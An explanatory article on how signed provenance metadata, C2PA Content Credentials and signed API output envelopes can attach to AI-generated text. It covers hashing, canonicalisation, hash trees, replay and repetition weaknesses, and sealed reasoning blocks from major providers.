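# Signed provenance metadata for AI-generated text and how copying removes it

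## What a signature on a text can prove

Signed provenance metadata is a record of where a piece of content came from, with a digital signature that lets anyone check the record for alterations. Camera makers, photo-editing programs and AI image generators already attach such records to pictures. Similarly, the organisation that runs an AI model, called the provider, can sign the text the model produces, and a reader can later check the signature. The signature normally sits beside the words, in a file, a web page or a structured response from the provider's servers, so someone who copies only the words leaves the signature behind.

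A signature that stays in place still proves less than many people assume. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on images, audio and video, found general confusion about the purpose and limits of such methods. The finding comes from a supporter of these methods, since Microsoft helped found the field's main standard.

### From a sentence to a certificate

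A computer usually stores the sentence "The ferry leaves at nine." as 25 bytes, one for each letter, space and full stop. Signing it starts with a hash function, which turns data of almost any size into a fixed-length value called a hash. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies functions that produce hashes of 160 to 512 bits. With SHA-256, one of these functions, the hash is 256 bits long whether the text is the ferry sentence or a novel. Changing "nine" to "ten", or adding a space at the end, produces a different hash.

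NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires a hash function for which no feasible amount of computing can find either an input that gives a hash chosen in advance or two different inputs that give the same hash. These properties allow a short hash to stand in for a long text.

The provider also needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Its software combines the hash of the ferry sentence with the private key to produce the digital signature, a string of bits that goes out with the sentence. The reader's software hashes the sentence again with the same function, then runs a calculation on the hash, the signature and the public key. The calculation succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and the sentence has not changed since it was signed. The reader never sees the private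 key and so cannot make new signatures.

NIST's *Digital Signatures*, an overview page, sums up the result as two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown the text later. (The algorithms in the 2023 standard would probably not hold against a large quantum computer. In August 2024 the US government approved standards for two more, both derived from submissions to a NIST project, that should resist one.)

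Checking a signature shows only that it matches a public key, not who owns the key. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign the ferry sentence and claim that the signer was a famous AI company. NIST gives the example of a stranger who claims to be the President of the United States. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a small file containing the owner's identity and public key, signed by a certification authority, an organisation that both sides trust, after it has checked who the owner is. The authority should also check that the applicant has the private key. Otherwise a company could get its own name attached to a rival's public key and then claim the rival's signed output as its own.

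### Four ways to mark or trace a text

Signed metadata is one of several ways to link a text to the model that produced it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A C2PA record contains signed statements about the content's origin and edits, and a hash that ties them to that exact content. The record is called a manifest or, for the general public, a Content Credential.

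A watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of a system that might choose "start" more often than "begin" where either would fit. Over a long enough passage, such choices add up to a pattern that software can detect. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says its text watermark adds nothing to the text and uses no hidden characters. Copying the words therefore copies the pattern. Detection needs a fair number of words, and five are far too few.

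The two kinds of mark also differ in who can check them. Anyone with the provider's public key can check a signature, and the provider wants everyone to have that key. Detecting a watermark usually takes a secret key or access to a detector that someone else runs. Young and colleagues warn that such access can allow "oracle attacks", in which an attacker uses a detector's answers to work out how to defeat the watermark. They recommend safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone opens a detector to the public.

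Fingerprints and logs add nothing to the text. A fingerprint is a value that software computes from the content and looks up in a database of stored values. It resembles a hash, but it is designed to stay the same after small edits, so that near copies still match. This occasionally produces a false match, and for images, audio and video Young and colleagues advise that a person review the candidates. A log is the provider's record of what its models returned, and only the provider or someone it gives access to can search it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging, watermarks and contractual warranties as complements to signed credentials, because many ordinary operations remove the credentials.

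### Origin, authorship and truth

If a provider has signed the ferry sentence and the check succeeds, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key vouched for these 25 bytes. If the certificate is sound, the reader also knows that the holder is the provider, unless someone has stolen the key. This is strong evidence of origin, because nobody without the key can invent a sentence, attribute it to the provider's model and produce a valid signature for it.

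A signature can be valid even when the text is wrong, for example when a model misstates a ferry's departure time. C2PA says in its explainer on Content Credentials that a check makes no judgement on whether the provenance information is true. The check covers whether the record is well formed and free from tampering, whether it belongs to the content, and whether the signer is on a known list of trusted signers. Whether to believe the content then depends on how much the reader trusts the signer.

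Authorship is harder to establish. A user might have written the ferry sentence herself and asked the model only to correct her spelling. The signature would still be valid because the provider's servers returned the sentence, even though every word is hers. This is common because people often use Claude to proofread, translate or summarise. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the output can carry a mark even where the ideas or the text came from elsewhere. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objects that the watermark flags text that the model only proofread.

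A text can pass between people and models several times. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI text, describes how it was written. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and wrote portions of early drafts, Schnell rewrote most sections and corrected errors, and another model then edited some of the language. Neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well. Schnell also separates four claims that people tend to treat as one: that a text resembles machine writing, that a model produced it, that a particular person used the model, and that this person broke a rule by doing so. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supported the one before. A valid signature firmly establishes which provider returned the bytes, so nobody has to guess from resemblance. It does little to support the claims about a person, which are usually the ones a teacher or an editor cares about most.

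A signature also doesn't guarantee that the recorded history is complete. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. C2PA gives the example of a picture that someone crops in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then opens in one that supports them. The crop is missing from the record, but C2PA's position is that whoever signs next implicitly attests to it, so people can still trust the picture if they trust that signer. The same could happen to an AI-generated answer that someone half rewrites before a publisher signs the page. I think this makes trust depend on the signer's reputation, so the arrangement works for a newspaper with a reputation to protect but offers little when the reader has never heard of the signer.

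A signature protects only the bytes it covers. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of C2PA, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the GPS location in a signed photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The checking tool reported no problem and displayed the false location, because the camera had stored it in a part of the file that the standard allows signers to leave unprotected. Similarly, if a signature on text covered only the body of an answer, someone could change the headline or the model's name without invalidating the signature.

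### What a check can return

A checker looking for a signature can come back with three results: valid, broken or absent.

Whether a signature counts as valid depends partly on the tool that checks it. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an AI-generated image that a photographer, Adam Horshack, signed with a Nikon Z6 III camera. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, one conforming tool, Adobe Inspect, still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The C2PA specifications make checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. The underlying cryptographic algorithms are well tested, so the fault lies in how the specifications use them.

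A broken result means that a signature is present but fails the check. Someone may have changed "nine" to "ten" to make a traveller miss the boat, or a word processor may have replaced straight quotation marks with curly ones. The check fails the same way in both cases. It can also fail when nobody has touched the content. Golaszewski and colleagues found an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. They attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. In Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation of a software library for C2PA records, "Invalid" covers records that the software cannot parse, and can also occur when a developer has switched validation off. A broken signature is a reason to stop relying on the record and look further, but it is weak evidence of forgery, partly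 because a forger could have deleted the signature.

Finding no signature is by far the most common result for text, and the easiest to misread. Almost nothing that people write carries a provider's signature, and neither does most model-written text once it leaves the place where the provider put it. Young and colleagues note that C2PA metadata works for text only inside structures that can hold metadata, such as Office documents and PDF files. If one student pastes a model's essay into an empty document and another writes an essay from scratch, the checker finds no signature in either file.

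The providers give similar warnings about their own tools. When OpenAI's file checker finds no signal, the file may still have come from OpenAI. It may predate the marking, come from an unsupported product, or have lost its metadata during upload, editing or conversion. The tool also checks only for signals that OpenAI issued, so it would find nothing in output from another company's model. Detectors can also miss watermarks in unedited text. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

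When asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe." That is about right for text. How far a missing mark should shift anyone's opinion depends on how much AI text carries marks, and that share is currently too uncertain to support a verdict on a single essay. A writer's personal signature would not settle the question either, because it would prove only that the writer vouched for the words, which a model could still have written.

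### Who would use a mark

Ordinary readers can check signed files more easily than text. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a public tool that runs in the reader's browser and looks for a Content Credential from Claude. It does not check text. Anthropic offers a watermark detector for text, in private preview, to regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and some others. As of December 2026, a reader with a paragraph from a chat message and no institutional affiliation can do very little with either tool.

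Publishers consider using signatures to authenticate their own articles and to screen submissions, but signatures suit only the first use. If a publisher signs its articles, readers who know the publisher can tell them from imitations. A valid signature from a model provider on a manuscript would reveal the use of a model, but a writer who wanted to hide that would send the text without the signature.

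Companies that collect web pages to train new models may want to filter out, or at least count, text written by earlier models. New Atlas' *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* cites a 2025 analysis by Ahrefs, a seller of search-marketing software, that found some machine-written text in roughly three-quarters of around 900,000 new web pages. Such pages may also contain human writing, and a single mark for a whole page would lead a collector to discard a good deal of it, so marks on individual passages would be more useful. Collectors can tolerate missed cases better than a teacher can tolerate a false accusation, since they only need to lower the proportion of machine text in a very large collection.

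A user may paste an assistant's earlier answer into a new conversation and ask the assistant to continue from it. Unless the system has kept the old conversation, the model has only the pasted text to go on, and the user may have altered the answer or made it up. If the signature came with the text, the software around the model could check whether the provider had signed exactly those characters. This check would not cover the user's original question unless the provider had signed that too.

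## Signing a model's output at the API

Most software that uses a model does so through an application programming interface (API). The program sends a request to the provider's servers and gets back a structured response. The response is the natural place for a signature because it is the last thing the provider controls. An output envelope is a response that contains both the model's text and signed facts about its origin.

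### Building and checking an envelope

Suppose a travel app asks a model about ferries, and the model replies with three paragraphs that start "The ferry leaves at nine." The answer is 900 bytes long, or roughly 150 words. The provider's software would handle it in this order:

1. It fixes the text. Safety filters, citations and formatting have to come first, since any later change would break the signature.
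2. It canonicalises the text, which means rewriting it into one agreed form so that harmless differences don't matter.
3. It hashes the canonical text.
4. It puts the hash in a record with the names of the provider and the model, the time, and an identifier for the key.
5. It signs the record with the private key.
6. It returns the text, the record and the signature together.

The envelope might look like this, with descriptions in place of the long values:

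```
{
  "text": "The ferry leaves at nine. ...",
  "provenance": {
    "canon": "nfc-lf",
    "hash": "(64 characters)",
    "key": "k7",
    "length": 900,
    "model": "example-model",
    "provider": "example.com",
    "signature": "(86 characters)",
    "time": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, which most APIs use. The "canon" field identifies the canonicalisation rules, so that the reader's software can apply the same ones. The record also needs a canonical form, because two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signed API responses, uses an existing standard that sets the order of fields, the spacing and how numbers are written. That standard doesn't change the characters inside the answer, so the second step still needs its own rules.

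Without indentation, the provenance record is 296 bytes, about a third of the length of the answer. Ed25519, the signature algorithm that Guan requires, produces a 64-byte signature, and a SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes. JSON can hold only printable characters, so here the signature is encoded as 86 characters and the hash as 64.

To check the envelope, the reader's software canonicalises and hashes the text it has and compares the result with the hash in the record. It then removes the signature, canonicalises the rest of the record, and checks the signature with the public key that matches the key identifier. Guan has issuers publish their keys at a fixed web address, but the software still needs its own list of trusted issuers. A provider that changes keys has to keep the old public keys online, or nobody will be able to check envelopes signed before the change.

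Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Guan's prototype, which ran on a single machine with a simulated provider, checking a simple response took a median of about half a millisecond.

AEX hashes the whole response object, including its identifier and token counts, so a reader who keeps only the answer and the signed record cannot check one against the other. The ferry envelope hashes only the text, so someone who saves an answer and its record in a notes file can still check the answer.

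### Agreeing on the bytes

Adding one character to a text changes its SHA-256 hash so much that comparing the old and new hashes doesn't reveal that the texts are similar. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb307d78094. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins with ef537f25c895bfa7.

The trouble comes from changes that few readers would notice. These are the usual ones, with the bytes in hexadecimal:

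| Difference | One form | Another form |
|---|---|---|
| Line break | 0A | 0D 0A |
| End of a line | nothing | 20 (a space) |
| Apostrophe | 27 (straight) | E2 80 99 (curly) |
| The letter é | C3 A9 (composed) | 65 CC 81 (decomposed) |

Line breaks are the easiest to deal with. Windows programs traditionally end a line with two bytes, while Linux and macOS use one. The three ferry paragraphs are separated by two blank lines, which makes four line breaks, so the 900-byte answer grows to 904 bytes if a Windows program converts it. Changing every line break to the one-byte form before hashing removes the problem and loses almost no information.

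Trailing spaces can also matter, because models often write in Markdown, a formatting language in which two spaces at the end of a line force a line break. If the canonical form drops them, someone could run the lines of an address together without breaking the signature, but if it keeps them, any editor that trims line endings will break it. Programmers who work with sealed API data seem to have run into the second problem already. In *fix(provider): preserve redacted_thinking blocks and fix signature validation*, a proposed software fix, DonaldoDes lists trimmed trailing spaces as one reason Anthropic's API rejected blocks that an application sent back. This is only one developer's diagnosis, but it is plausible.

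Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, allows é to be encoded as a single composed character or as a plain e followed by a separate accent, and treats the two as equivalent. They look the same but have different bytes. Unicode's Normalization Form C (NFC) uses the composed form wherever one exists, while Normalization Form D (NFD) separates the letter from its accent. "Café" is five bytes in NFC and six in NFD. It matters little which form the provider uses, as long as the reader's software uses the same one. Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text* describes a library that normalises text to NFC when people are expected to copy it. The same developers hash the raw bytes of source code and other structured files.

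Unicode's looser normalization forms are risky to apply before hashing. For example, NFKC turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so "10²" and "102" get the same hash.

No standard Unicode form merges straight and curly quotation marks, so a provider that wants its signatures to remain valid after text passes through a word processor has to merge them itself. This would do no harm in the ferry answer. But a curly quotation mark usually breaks a shell command or a Python program, and a signature over the merged form would still be valid for the broken code. The provider could merge the marks only in prose, but the reader's software would then have to distinguish code from prose in the same way.

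### Lessons from signed e-mail

E-mail users have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. PGP, an encryption program, offered "clear-signed" messages, in which the text stayed readable between marker lines and the signature followed as a block of letters and digits. PGP ignored differences in line breaks and trailing spaces when it computed the hash, but mail programs often also rewrapped long lines or changed the character encoding, which made the signature fail on a message nobody had tampered with. Readers also had to notice where the signed part began and ended, because someone could add a sentence above the first marker line and a careless reader would take it as signed.

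DKIM, which most large mail services now use, moved signing and checking from people to mail servers. The sending server signs each message, and the receiving server checks the signature with a public key it fetches from the sender's domain. The signer chooses between two canonical forms for the message body. "Simple" ignores only extra empty lines at the end. "Relaxed" also ignores spaces at the ends of lines and shrinks every run of spaces or tabs to a single space. Relaxed signatures survive more mail systems, but a mailing list that adds a footer breaks both kinds.

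DKIM's relaxed form would be a poor choice for a model that writes code, because it would produce the same hash if a line's indentation changed from eight spaces to four. In Python, that change can take the line out of a loop and alter what the program does.

A looser form survives more handling but lets more changes to the text go unnoticed. If a provider hashed only the letters and digits, the signature would survive nearly any reformatting, but "1.5 mg" and "15 mg" would have the same hash. A reasonable default for AI text is to standardize how line breaks and accents are encoded and leave everything else alone. A provider could also put a second, looser hash in the same record, which would add 75 bytes to the ferry envelope. The reader's software could then report either an exact match or a match apart from spacing and quotation marks, and the reader could decide whether that difference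 matters.

### Signing parts of an answer

People often quote one paragraph of a longer answer. If the provider has signed only the whole answer, nobody can check the quotation against the signature without the rest of the answer.

The provider could sign each paragraph separately. To stop people from dropping or reordering paragraphs, or mixing in some from another answer, each signature also has to cover an identifier for the answer, the paragraph's position and the total number of paragraphs.

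Alternatively, it could use a hash tree. The software hashes each of the three paragraphs. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, then joins that value with the third paragraph's hash and hashes again. The provider signs only this last value, the root. Someone who quotes the first paragraph supplies the hashes of the second and third, and the reader's software rebuilds the root from the quotation and those two hashes. For the third paragraph, one extra hash is enough. These are the costs for the 900-byte answer, counting only raw signatures and hashes:

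| What the provider signs | Signature bytes for the answer | What a reader needs to check one paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 64 | All 900 bytes and the signature |
| Each paragraph | 192 | The paragraph and its signature |
| The root of a hash tree | 64 | The paragraph, one or two 32-byte hashes and the signature |

The tree saves little space with three paragraphs. Separate signatures for a thousand paragraphs would take up 64,000 bytes, while a tree would still need one signature and at most ten extra hashes for each quotation.

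A hash tree can reveal paragraphs that the quoter left out. If an omitted paragraph is just "No.", anyone can hash "No." and compare the result with that paragraph's hash. The usual defence is to add a secret random value to each paragraph before hashing it, and to reveal the value only with that paragraph.

Neither method helps when only half a sentence is copied, and signing smaller pieces soon adds a lot of data. If the ferry answer has nine sentences, signing each one separately takes 576 bytes in total, nearly two-thirds of the length of the text. Small signed pieces are also easier to misuse. A model might describe a mistaken belief in one sentence and correct it in the next. If someone copied only the first sentence with its signature, the provider would appear to endorse the mistake.

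### Streamed answers

Chat products usually show an answer as the model produces it, in chunks of a word or less, so the provider can't sign the full text before the reader sees the beginning. Signing every chunk would be wasteful. If the ferry answer arrives in 225 chunks of about four bytes, the signatures alone come to 14,400 bytes, 16 times the size of the text.

Guan uses a hash chain instead. The chain starts with a hash of the user's request. For each chunk, the software hashes the chunk together with its number, joins the result to the previous value in the chain, and hashes again. In simplified form:

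chain₀ = H(request)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(i, chunkᵢ))

The provider signs the last value, so one 64-byte signature covers the content, order and number of the chunks. It can also sign earlier values as checkpoints. If the connection then drops, the reader's software can report that the text up to the last checkpoint is genuine but the answer is incomplete. Without a checkpoint, the software would have no signature to check.

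The chain's final value depends on where the chunks begin and end, so a company's gateway that merges small chunks into larger ones changes that value even though the words stay the same. Guan proposes that each trusted intermediary sign a receipt for its change. This works inside a company's systems but helps little when a reader has only the text. The provider would serve that reader better by hashing the assembled answer at the end and signing it, as in the ferry envelope.

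### What providers seal today

The large providers already return sealed data from their APIs to protect the model's reasoning, and two of them call this data a signature. Recent models work through a problem before they answer. Providers keep the raw reasoning secret, but the model may need it again on the next turn. If the provider doesn't store the conversation, the developer's application has to receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request.

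Anthropic's API returns Claude's reasoning in "thinking blocks", each with a signature field. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, this field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When an application sends a block back, the API uses the signature to verify that Claude produced it. The answer follows in a separate text block, which has no signature in Anthropic's examples.

Google's thought signatures can appear alongside ordinary text. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes them as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process, which may accompany a call to an outside tool or the last part of an answer. With Gemini 3 models, omitting a required signature from a tool call causes an error, but omitting one from text does not. Google also documents a placeholder value for tool calls that its API didn't generate, such as those in a conversation moved from another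 company's model. A newer Korean version of the page, *사고 서명*, adds that the signatures never expire and that applications should return them only within the same conversation, model and cloud project. If the history doesn't match, the service leaves out the old reasoning and continues.

Developers who don't let OpenAI store their conversations can request encrypted reasoning items and send them back later, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide current in June 2026. OpenAI doesn't use the word "signature". *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, another OpenAI guide, explains that OpenAI decrypts the items in memory, uses them for the next response and discards them. The answer text in that guide's full example of a response object has no signature.

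Outsiders can't check any of these seals. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) and concluded that they appear to use authenticated encryption. This method normally uses one secret key both to seal the data and to check it, so the provider has no public key to share. Anthropic's block contains a 64-byte field, the length of an Ed25519 signature, but Green's tests found no signature. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of technical measures for governing AI, found that two of four vendors offered signing for reasoning or tool calls. It says this signing lets the provider itself confirm continuity and integrity, but provenance for third parties would need further specification.

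Anthropic protects answer text to some extent on its newer models. *Preserved thinking*, from Anthropic's developer documentation, says that a thinking block depends on every earlier message in the conversation. If someone edits an old answer, any thinking block in a later turn fails its check. The latest answer isn't protected this way, because no block follows it yet. The check also works only inside Anthropic's API, so a newspaper that receives a screenshot or a pasted paragraph can't use it.

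### Proposals for a public check

AEX, a recent proposal by Guan, would add one signed object to existing API responses without changing anything else in them. A client can mark the signature as required, so that a service that can't provide one must return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

The signature does not prove which model ran. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services posing as official model APIs. Researchers had used them in 187 papers, and nearly 46% of the services that the auditors tested failed a check of the model's identity. Checking for the real provider's signature would expose such a reseller. But if a provider quietly substituted a cheaper model, its envelope would still be valid, because the "model" field contains only what the provider claims.

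Some researchers want to replace the provider's word with proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary processor. It would tie the request and the visible answer to a model configuration that the provider committed to earlier, including the weights and any hidden instructions, without revealing them. The proof allows for a small share of irregular computation, below a public threshold. *ZKPROV* (2025) would instead let a user confirm that an answer came from a model trained on datasets that an authority had certified, without seeing the data. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. Guan suggests that such an environment could also sign the envelopes. These methods would help a customer who suspects a provider of cheating, but they add little for someone who trusts the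 provider and only wants to know whether a text is its output.

The envelope described in *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (Egami and Hamasaki, 2026) records more than AEX does. It puts the full prompt, the model, its settings, a confidence score and, where available, the model's reasoning under one signature. In the paper's example, Egami is the signer and the model is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to run. The signature therefore shows that Egami vouches for the text, and OpenAI plays no part in it. The same would apply to any open-weight model, because whoever runs the model holds the signing key.

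Egami and Hamasaki tested whether such records help people choose training data. A small model trained on answers selected with the help of the records met 47.3% of the requirements in a set of test prompts, against 45.5% for a model trained on randomly chosen answers. This modest gain comes from the prompts in the records, and the experiment didn't test the signatures. They also admit that issuers have little reason to publish such records, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

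### Repeated text

A user can paste in any text and ask the model to repeat it word for word. If the model complies, the provider signs the output. The signature therefore proves that the provider sent the text, but not that its model composed it.

Someone who wants to accuse a student of cheating could have a model repeat the student's essay, then show the signed copy to the teacher. The timestamp in the signed copy would help the student if she could show an earlier dated draft, but otherwise it might count against her. Someone else could get a model to repeat an invented claim about a bank and circulate it as the provider's signed statement.

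The main remedy is to sign a hash of the request along with the answer. This would add a field of about 77 bytes to the ferry envelope. The teacher could then ask the accuser for the request and check it against the hash. If the request contains the essay, the accusation fails. If the accuser refuses to show the request, the teacher has good reason to ignore the signature.

For this to work, the hash has to cover everything the model received, including earlier messages, attached files and any instructions from the company that built the app. Otherwise the accuser could put the essay in a part that the hash leaves out. But users often can't see the app's instructions, which the company may want to keep secret, so they couldn't reproduce a single hash of everything. Separate hashes for the user's messages and the company's instructions would let each side reveal its own part.

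The provider could also measure how much of the answer already appears in the request and sign that figure. A figure of 98% would show that the model mostly repeated the user's text, without revealing the request. This would catch plain repetition but miss cases where the user supplied the text in another language and asked for a translation.

### Replay

Someone can also reuse a valid envelope in a misleading context. Suppose a model answers "Yes, that is safe" to a question about drinking tap water. Someone could show the signed answer under a question about mixing two cleaning products, and the signature would still be valid. They could also show the ferry answer in winter, when the boat leaves at ten. Spammers exploit DKIM in a similar way by getting a reputable mail service to sign one message, then sending identical copies to huge numbers of people. The copies still pass verification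 because the signature doesn't depend on who receives the message.

The sealed reasoning blocks had the same weakness. Cryptography Engineering reported in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unmodified blocks in other conversations and other accounts. Green inferred that each company probably used a single key for all its customers. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, and OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the result.

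Anthropic has since tightened its rules because, according to a support article also titled *Preserved thinking*, people who wanted to train rival models on Claude's reasoning were editing earlier parts of conversations to extract it. The API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on four other models. On some models, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. An application that shortens old messages to save space may now get an error, unless it lets the API discard the affected reasoning.

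An output envelope could use the same remedies. A hash of the request ties the answer to its question, which solves the cleaning products case. The time in the record solves the ferry case if the reader checks it. For automatic checks, Guan adds a nonce, a random value that the client sends with the request and the provider returns under the signature. Software that has just sent a new nonce can reject an old answer. A person who comes across the answer a year later never sent a nonce, so she can't make this check. Tying the envelope to an account would stop other people from presenting it as their own, but would also defeat the purpose of a signature that any reader can check.

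Most of these remedies sacrifice some privacy. Publishing the whole prompt, as Egami and Hamasaki do, settles most disputes about repeated text, but prompts contain medical questions, company documents and other people's names. A hash doesn't show the prompt directly, but Guan warns that an observer can guess a short request by hashing likely ones until one matches. An ordinary laptop can try millions of short questions in seconds. Guan recommends nonces here too, with the provider hashing the nonce and the request together. This prevents people from preparing a list of hashes in advance and hides the fact that two users asked the same thing. However, the signed object in Guan's example also contains the nonce, so anyone who has that object can still test guesses against it. Adding a random value that the user keeps secret, and reveals only together with the question, would prevent this guessing.

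Signing also makes leaks more damaging. DKIM signatures have helped outsiders confirm that leaked e-mails were genuine years after they were sent. If providers signed every answer together with a hash of the request, anyone who obtained a private conversation and its envelopes could prove that it was real. This is a good reason to let users choose whether the signature covers the request, even though an envelope without the request hash is open to both repetition and replay.

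## Attaching Content Credentials to documents and web pages

An output envelope is useful to programs, but people usually read AI text in documents or on web pages. For these, a C2PA manifest serves much the same purpose, and it can be embedded in the file or stored at an address the file links to.

### Inside a manifest

A manifest has three parts. The assertions are statements about the content, such as what made it and which edits followed. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The claim signature covers the claim. If someone alters an assertion, it no longer matches its hash in the claim, and if they alter the claim to fit, the signature fails. In outline, a manifest for a web page with the ferry answer might look like this:

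```
Assertions
  actions      created by example-model
               source type: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
  data hash    (SHA-256 value)
               skip 8,000 bytes after the first 500
Claim          list of the assertions, with a hash of each
Signature      made over the claim, with the signer's certificate
```

Version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026) separates assertions the signer made from those its software merely gathered. A chat product could put its model's name in the first group and a title the user typed in the second.

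Since version 2.1, every ordinary manifest has to record whether the software created the content or opened an existing file. For created content, a source type records how it was made. The source type for a model's output is trainedAlgorithmicMedia, a term from the International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news. The council's term for existing material that a model has edited is compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia. It would suit the user who wrote the ferry sentence herself and only wanted her spelling corrected, as long as the product could detect that she had asked for nothing else.

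The data hash is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to one exact file. The manifest is inside the file and contains the hash, so the signer has to leave the manifest's bytes out when computing the hash. Suppose the finished page is 12,000 bytes long and the manifest takes up 8,000 of them, starting after the first 500. The signer hashes the first 500 bytes and the last 3,500, and records the gap in the assertion. The reader's software skips the same bytes. The signer has to know the size of the gap before signing, so its software usually reserves space for the manifest and fills it in afterwards.

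Anyone can change the bytes in the gap without affecting this hash. That does little harm if the gap contains only the manifest, which has its own signature. Wider gaps are riskier. Version 2.2 let signers leave a file's ordinary metadata out of the hash too, and Golaszewski and colleagues used an unprotected part of this kind to put a false GPS location into a signed photograph. C2PA has removed some compulsory gaps for video files after finding they were insecure.

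### Checking a manifest

The specification sets out validation in this order:

1. Find the active manifest, which is the most recent one in the file.
2. Read the claim and check its form.
3. Check the signature and the signer's certificate.
4. Check the time-stamp, if there is one.
5. Look for information that the certificate's issuer has revoked it.
6. Check the assertions against the claim.
7. Check the manifests of any ingredients, meaning earlier files that went into this one.
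8. Hash the content and compare the result with the hard binding.

The content comes last, so software that stopped after the third step would accept a genuine manifest that someone had moved from another file.

A separate authority issues the time-stamp, which shows that the certificate was still valid when the signer used it, so the manifest can pass validation long after the certificate expires. The standard uses time-stamps to prevent failures like that of the Arizona image, which stopped passing within a year. A signer may omit the time-stamp, for example because its device was offline. Another program can add one later, but that only proves that the file existed by the later date.

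C2PA decides which signers to trust using a list of certification authorities, which it introduced with version 2.0 in January 2024. These authorities issue certificates to hardware and software products, not to people. Version 2.0 also dropped the fields that identified the people involved. A credential on a PDF can therefore show that the file was exported from ChatGPT but not who asked for it. OpenAI confirms that its marks contain nothing about the user, the organisation or the prompt.

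A manifest is "valid" if its signature and hashes are correct, and "trusted" if its certificate also traces back to the list. Anyone can make a certificate with a famous company's name on it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the company's image-checking service reports a detection in either state if the manifest names OpenAI as the issuer and records AI generation, so a careful user should check that the state is "trusted".

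Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. All three involve many documents, so the advice matters at least as much for text as for photographs.

### How text formats gained support

C2PA's early versions concentrated on pictures, sound and video. It has added places for text gradually:

| Version | Date | What changed for text |
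|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | April 2023 | Updated guidance for PDF, which C2PA already supported |
| 1.4 | November 2023 | Word, OpenDocument, EPUB and other ZIP-based files; manifests for parts of a PDF |
| 2.3 | December 2025 | Plain text, by means of invisible characters |
| 2.4 | 2026 | HTML, and structured text such as source code and Markdown |

Sources give different dates for version 2.3 of the C2PA specification because the document is dated January 5, 2026, but C2PA announced it on February 9. C2PA had not announced version 2.4 on its news page by the end of July. The clearest account of version 2.4 is *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, Encypher's documentation for its free software library. Encypher sells signing services and helped write the text part of the standard. Its library follows appendix A.7 for HTML, A.8 for plain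 text and A.9 for structured text. In version 2.3, A.7 covered plain text, so a reference to "A.7" is ambiguous without a version number.

In January 2026, about a month after version 2.3 of the C2PA specification came out and before version 2.4, Young and colleagues at Microsoft judged that secure metadata suits only a limited range of text scenarios. Their judgement now looks too narrow for web pages and source code, which have a defined place for a manifest. It still holds for most everyday text, because a manifest in the head of a web page isn't copied when someone pastes a paragraph from the page into an e-mail. Only the invisible-character method is designed to keep the manifest with copied text.

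### Word, OpenDocument and EPUB files

A Word document is a ZIP archive, a single file that contains several compressed ones. One holds the text, and others hold styles and images. OpenDocument and EPUB files work the same way. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, places the manifest in the archive's META-INF folder under the name content_credential.c2pa.

The signer hashes every file in the archive except the manifest, then hashes the archive's directory, which lists all the files. Without the second hash, someone could add an extra file unnoticed. But the directory also lists the manifest, which doesn't exist yet, so the signer's software first stores a placeholder of zeros large enough for the finished manifest. It then hashes the directory, puts the hash in the manifest, signs, and writes the result over the zeros. A ZIP directory normally stores a checksum for each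 file. The manifest's checksum would change at this last step, so C2PA requires it to be zero.

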